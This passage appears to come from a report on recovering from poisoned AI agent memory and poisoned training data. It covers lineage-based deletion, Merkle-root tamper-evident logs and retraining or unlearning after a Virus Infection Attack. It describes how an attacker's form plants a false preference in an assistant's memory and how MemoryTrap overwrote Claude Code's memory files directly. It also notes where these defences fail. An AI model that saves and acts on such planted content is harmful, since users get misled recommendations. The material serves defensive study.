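Knowing which agent wrote an entry helps little when a single assistant writes them all, because deleting that assistant's entries would empty the store. Recording the document each entry came from would narrow the search. In MemLineage, each entry includes a hash of its source data, so an operator could look up every entry with the same hash. Even then, deleting every entry derived from the conference form would also remove the fact that the user is vegetarian.

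**Deleting by lineage** uses the derivation graph that MemLineage builds for its labels. The operator starts at the bad entry, follows the links to everything derived from it, and deletes or rebuilds each item. Ouyang and Hou include recovery demonstrations among their scripted tests, which produce identical output on every run, so others can easily check the mechanism. But the scripts fix the attacker's behaviour and don't call a real language model, so they are not evidence of how often recovery would work on the messier links that a real agent records.

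How many good entries lineage deletion removes depends on which links the system keeps. If the system links each new entry to everything in the context, deletion removes many good entries along with the poisoned ones. In HERMES, where that context includes the whole memory file, every entry written in sessions after the poisoning would count as a descendant, and lineage deletion would remove about as much as a rollback. Keeping only links above an influence threshold spares more good entries but may miss a poisoned summary. The loss of eight useful entries in the invented example is therefore a best case.

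### Tamper-evident logs

All of these methods except a wipe rely on records, and an attacker who could quietly edit the records could hide an entry from the repair. MemLineage guards against this with a Merkle log, which combines the hashes of all its entries into one short value called the root. For a log of four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

H is the hash function. Changing one character in any entry changes that entry's hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root. An operator who keeps an earlier root somewhere safe can recompute it from the log and see whether anything has changed. Checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes rather than the whole log, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below.

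When the operator deletes an entry, the log keeps a note of the deletion, called a tombstone. This helps if somebody later asks why the assistant stopped recommending a certain site.

A matching root shows that an entry hasn't changed since the system logged it, but not that its content is true. If the assistant reads the attacker's form and saves the false travel preference in the normal way, the log will protect the false preference from alteration. Most of the attacks in this literature work like that, so checking the root would not detect them.

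The log is more useful against an attack like MemoryTrap, in which the attacker's program overwrote Claude Code's memory files directly, but it would help only if the program could not also use the signing keys or replace the saved root. Ouyang and Hou assume that the attacker has not compromised the host software and cannot read the keys, but a program running under the user's own account may well break that assumption.

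### When the poison is in a model's weights

Deleting a poisoned synthetic dataset does not repair a model that has already trained on it. The most direct repair is to return to a version of the model from before the poisoned training, clean the data and train again. This can be very expensive, and its success depends on how well the developer can clean the data.

The filter tested against the Virus Infection Attack would miss most of the poison in the best-hidden version of the attack. In a set of 10,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, it would remove about 58 poisoned examples and 1,333 clean ones at the detection rates given earlier. The poisoned share would fall only from 2% to about 1.6%. With randomly placed poison, it would fall to about 0.3%. A developer would still have to test the retrained model, since a small share of poison may be enough to teach it the false statement.

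Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. The developer still has to find the poisoned examples first, which is hard when the poison is one sentence in an otherwise ordinary travel itinerary.

Lineage records for datasets would at least show developers where to look for poisoned data. If each synthetic example carried the name and version of the model that generated it, a developer who learned that the model was poisoned could find every dataset containing its output and every later model trained on those datasets. Without those records, someone who trained a model on a dataset downloaded a year earlier has no way to tell whether a warning about the generating model applies to their own.
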